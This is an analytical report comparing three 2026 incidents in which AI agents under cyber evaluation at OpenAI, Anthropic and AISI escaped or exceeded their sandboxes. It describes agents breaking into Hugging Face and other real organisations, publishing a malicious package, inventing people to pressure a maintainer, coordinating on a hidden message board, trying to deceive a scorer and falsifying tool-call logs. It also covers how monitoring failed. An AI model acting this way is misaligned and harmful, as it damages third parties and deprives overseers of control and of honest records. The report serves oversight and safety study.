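OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but on 8 July they reached the internet through a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle customers' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

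Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on another machine. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environment. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. In six runs, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In one of those runs, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

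AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

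| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared authority | Attack one target through one named flaw | Find the flag; no limit on where to look | Solve the exercise; no list of forbidden actions online |
| Boundary the testers relied on | Network isolation | Network isolation | The model's own restraint on the internet |
| Evidence about the boundary | Signs since May that agents could get past it | A mistaken belief that the network was closed | Experience with earlier, weaker models |
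| First to notice | Hugging Face | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | AISI's security team |

### What the agents had permission to do

OpenAI gave the most specific instructions, and its agents ignored them on the largest scale. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

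The instructions said that each agent should use only the named flaw and would fail if it used another method. The agents discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it. They recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the group. They spent days trying to deceive OpenAI's scorer about their methods, but as METR understands it, the scorer never checked which method an agent had used.

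Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had listed the systems in scope. AISI writes that before the incident, it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed explicit limits on what they did online. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI's longer technical report names five possible contributing factors, including the safeguards AISI had switched off.

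These explanations rely on hindsight, but AISI's later supply chain tests of GPT-6 Astra partly support them, since attacks became rare once the instructions ruled out internet access. Better wording still can't replace a boundary, because OpenAI's agents broke a clear rule.

### A closed network that was open

Anthropic's case is the simplest control failure. Both Anthropic and Irregular believed that the network was closed, and neither discovered the mistake until July, although the earliest incidents date from April. They could have found it with a basic negative test, such as trying to reach an outside address from one of the affected machines. Anthropic now lists careful checking of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Testers already had good reason to do this before running a hacking exercise on the network.

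Finding the fault by watching the model would have taken much longer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them, about one in 23,500, led to break-ins. At that rate, someone who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of seeing no break-ins.

Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). That is right about the network, which would have been just as open if no model had used it, but it understates the models' failure. In all four runs that affected one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

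### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's case is different because the company knew about the route. It had set up the package service so that agents wouldn't need to contact public websites directly, and it underestimated what they could do with that service. OpenAI's report shows that evidence against the boundary had been building up for weeks:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
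- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found and switched to a rebuilt copy.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service.

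Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

The signs from May and June look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. An agent that probes a network during a hacking test may seem to be doing its job, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand what the message board meant. What happened after 5 July is harder to excuse this way, because by then the responders knew that part of the boundary had failed completely.

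OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, but the agents found another. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. Like any failed attack in a red-team exercise, each showed only that one particular attempt didn't work. To learn more, OpenAI would have needed people or agents to attack the rebuilt service in new ways before it restarted the tests.

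No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox or tried to. But the sandbox protected only AISI's systems, and nothing limited what agents could do to third parties online. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, so it could have used them here.

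### Who noticed, and how late

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. They reported these to Hugging Face on 20 July and learnt that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

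The two companies had in effect reconciled their records by accident. Their lists of stolen credentials overlapped, and both had found the same outside account, which the agents had used to store files. OpenAI hadn't found the connection from its own records in the nine days since the attack began. People familiar with the investigation similarly told iTnews (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*) that OpenAI noticed the attack well after Hugging Face had contained it.

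Anthropic started its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions, which might have remained unknown without the review.

AISI was much faster. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation.

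Services Australia did not hear about the access to the Medicare portal for at least two months. That delay is evidence about detection and notification, but it doesn't show how often agents do such things. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) summarises a September statement in which OpenAI promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents. The summary links the promise to an earlier breakout in the spring that OpenAI had not reported and that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. Until such reporting is prompt and routine, a company that finds an unexplained entry in its records shouldn't assume that an AI developer would already have told it.

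### What the behaviour says about deployed agents

AISI's headline figure of 10 runs in 122 combines models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none.

The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. One agent also took most of the 19 actions as part of a single line of activity. These actions are good evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

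The test conditions further limit what the figure shows. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its scope. Agents in some other runs misbehaved even though they had all the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't explain every case.

Impossible tasks clearly affected what agents discussed at OpenAI. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators put the share of impossible tasks at roughly 30% to 40%. A payments agent will rarely face a task that nobody can complete, but it will sometimes face one that it can't complete within its permissions, such as paying an invoice with no delivery record.

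OpenAI argues that its products are much safer than the agents in the test. After the incident, it measured how often models attacked the infrastructure around ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and software. A separate model, which reviews risky tool calls in OpenAI's coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

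These results make it unreasonable to apply the test behaviour directly to ChatGPT. But they are preliminary, and OpenAI produced them itself. "Could fall" describes a possible reduction, not an average one. A hundredfold reduction also doesn't give an absolute rate, so even a hundredth of 700 attackers would still be seven.

Agents in ordinary use have also exceeded their permissions, with smaller consequences. The Australian government's cyber security agency describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed (ASD, 2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had approved neither action. The gym's system evidently didn't enforce its rule on early booking against the assistant.

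The three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents also behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was not, partly because it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof of a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after breaking in. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better but warns against concluding this from three uncontrolled cases. AISI's results are another reason for caution, because Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions they recorded, even though it is newer than Opus 4.7.

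### Where OpenAI and the outside investigators differ

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's in advance. They disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

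A Hugging Face employee gave a milder description, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). This can be true of how the agents moved through the company's systems, even though METR found that they knew they shouldn't be there. Their motive matters to OpenAI, which has to decide what to change in training, but it doesn't change the finding about the control, because the network boundary failed regardless.

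OpenAI and METR have a more important disagreement about the records. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found altered tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received, or about 7%. One of these transcripts showed a harmless command when the agent had run something else. All the alterations METR found were small tests, and its automated search missed some known cases.

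The two statements might refer to different logs, but METR believed it was working from the real transcripts. If so, an agent that gains control of the software running its tool calls can falsify the record of those calls. The invented company's auditor would have the same problem if the payments agent could write to the gateway's log, which is another reason to get the list of transfers from the bank.

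METR's account has serious limits. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied on agents to analyze them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. METR noticed no deliberate deception by them but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach and the planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes it. The Redwood Research investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation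 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), also says that OpenAI defined the period.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An auditor would treat this as a limit on objectivity, though METR's openness about it is a good sign. METR's report is the best outside evidence about how the agents behaved, but it provides no assurance about OpenAI's controls.

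### What changed afterwards

OpenAI says it now requires high-risk test agents to run in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network restrictions. It is expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Some measures listed under "Changes made" were unfinished in August, including a tool for stopping evaluations across the company.

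Even the clean-up showed how hard it is to keep a complete inventory. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. Six days later, they shut down another version they had missed.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a useful check, but OpenAI already knew what the monitoring had to find, much as Zabolotnii did when writing the first test cases for the gate. The claim would be stronger if the monitoring had caught new kinds of misbehaviour that outsiders had planted.

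Anthropic planned to monitor evaluation transcripts continuously and to check its vendors more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training and changed its organisation. AISI is building detailed network controls and live monitoring for its cyber exercises. It will also check that agents can solve each exercise by the intended route, and is reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

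Outside checking had barely begun when the organisations published these plans. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, validated OpenAI's key findings and helped identify improvements, which is different from testing whether the new controls work over time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the repairs, is internal, and the committee above it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic was still discussing a review with METR in July, and AISI hadn't yet agreed the scope of its own METR review when it published its report.

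According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's countermeasures address the causes. This could take weeks or months. It would help explain the agents' behaviour, but evidence about the boundary requires repeated attempts to cross it throughout the period in which people rely on it.

OpenAI intends to have its own models attack its research environments continuously. Dated results from those attacks, including the successful ones, would be much better evidence than a list of changes, especially if an outsider chose some of the attacks.
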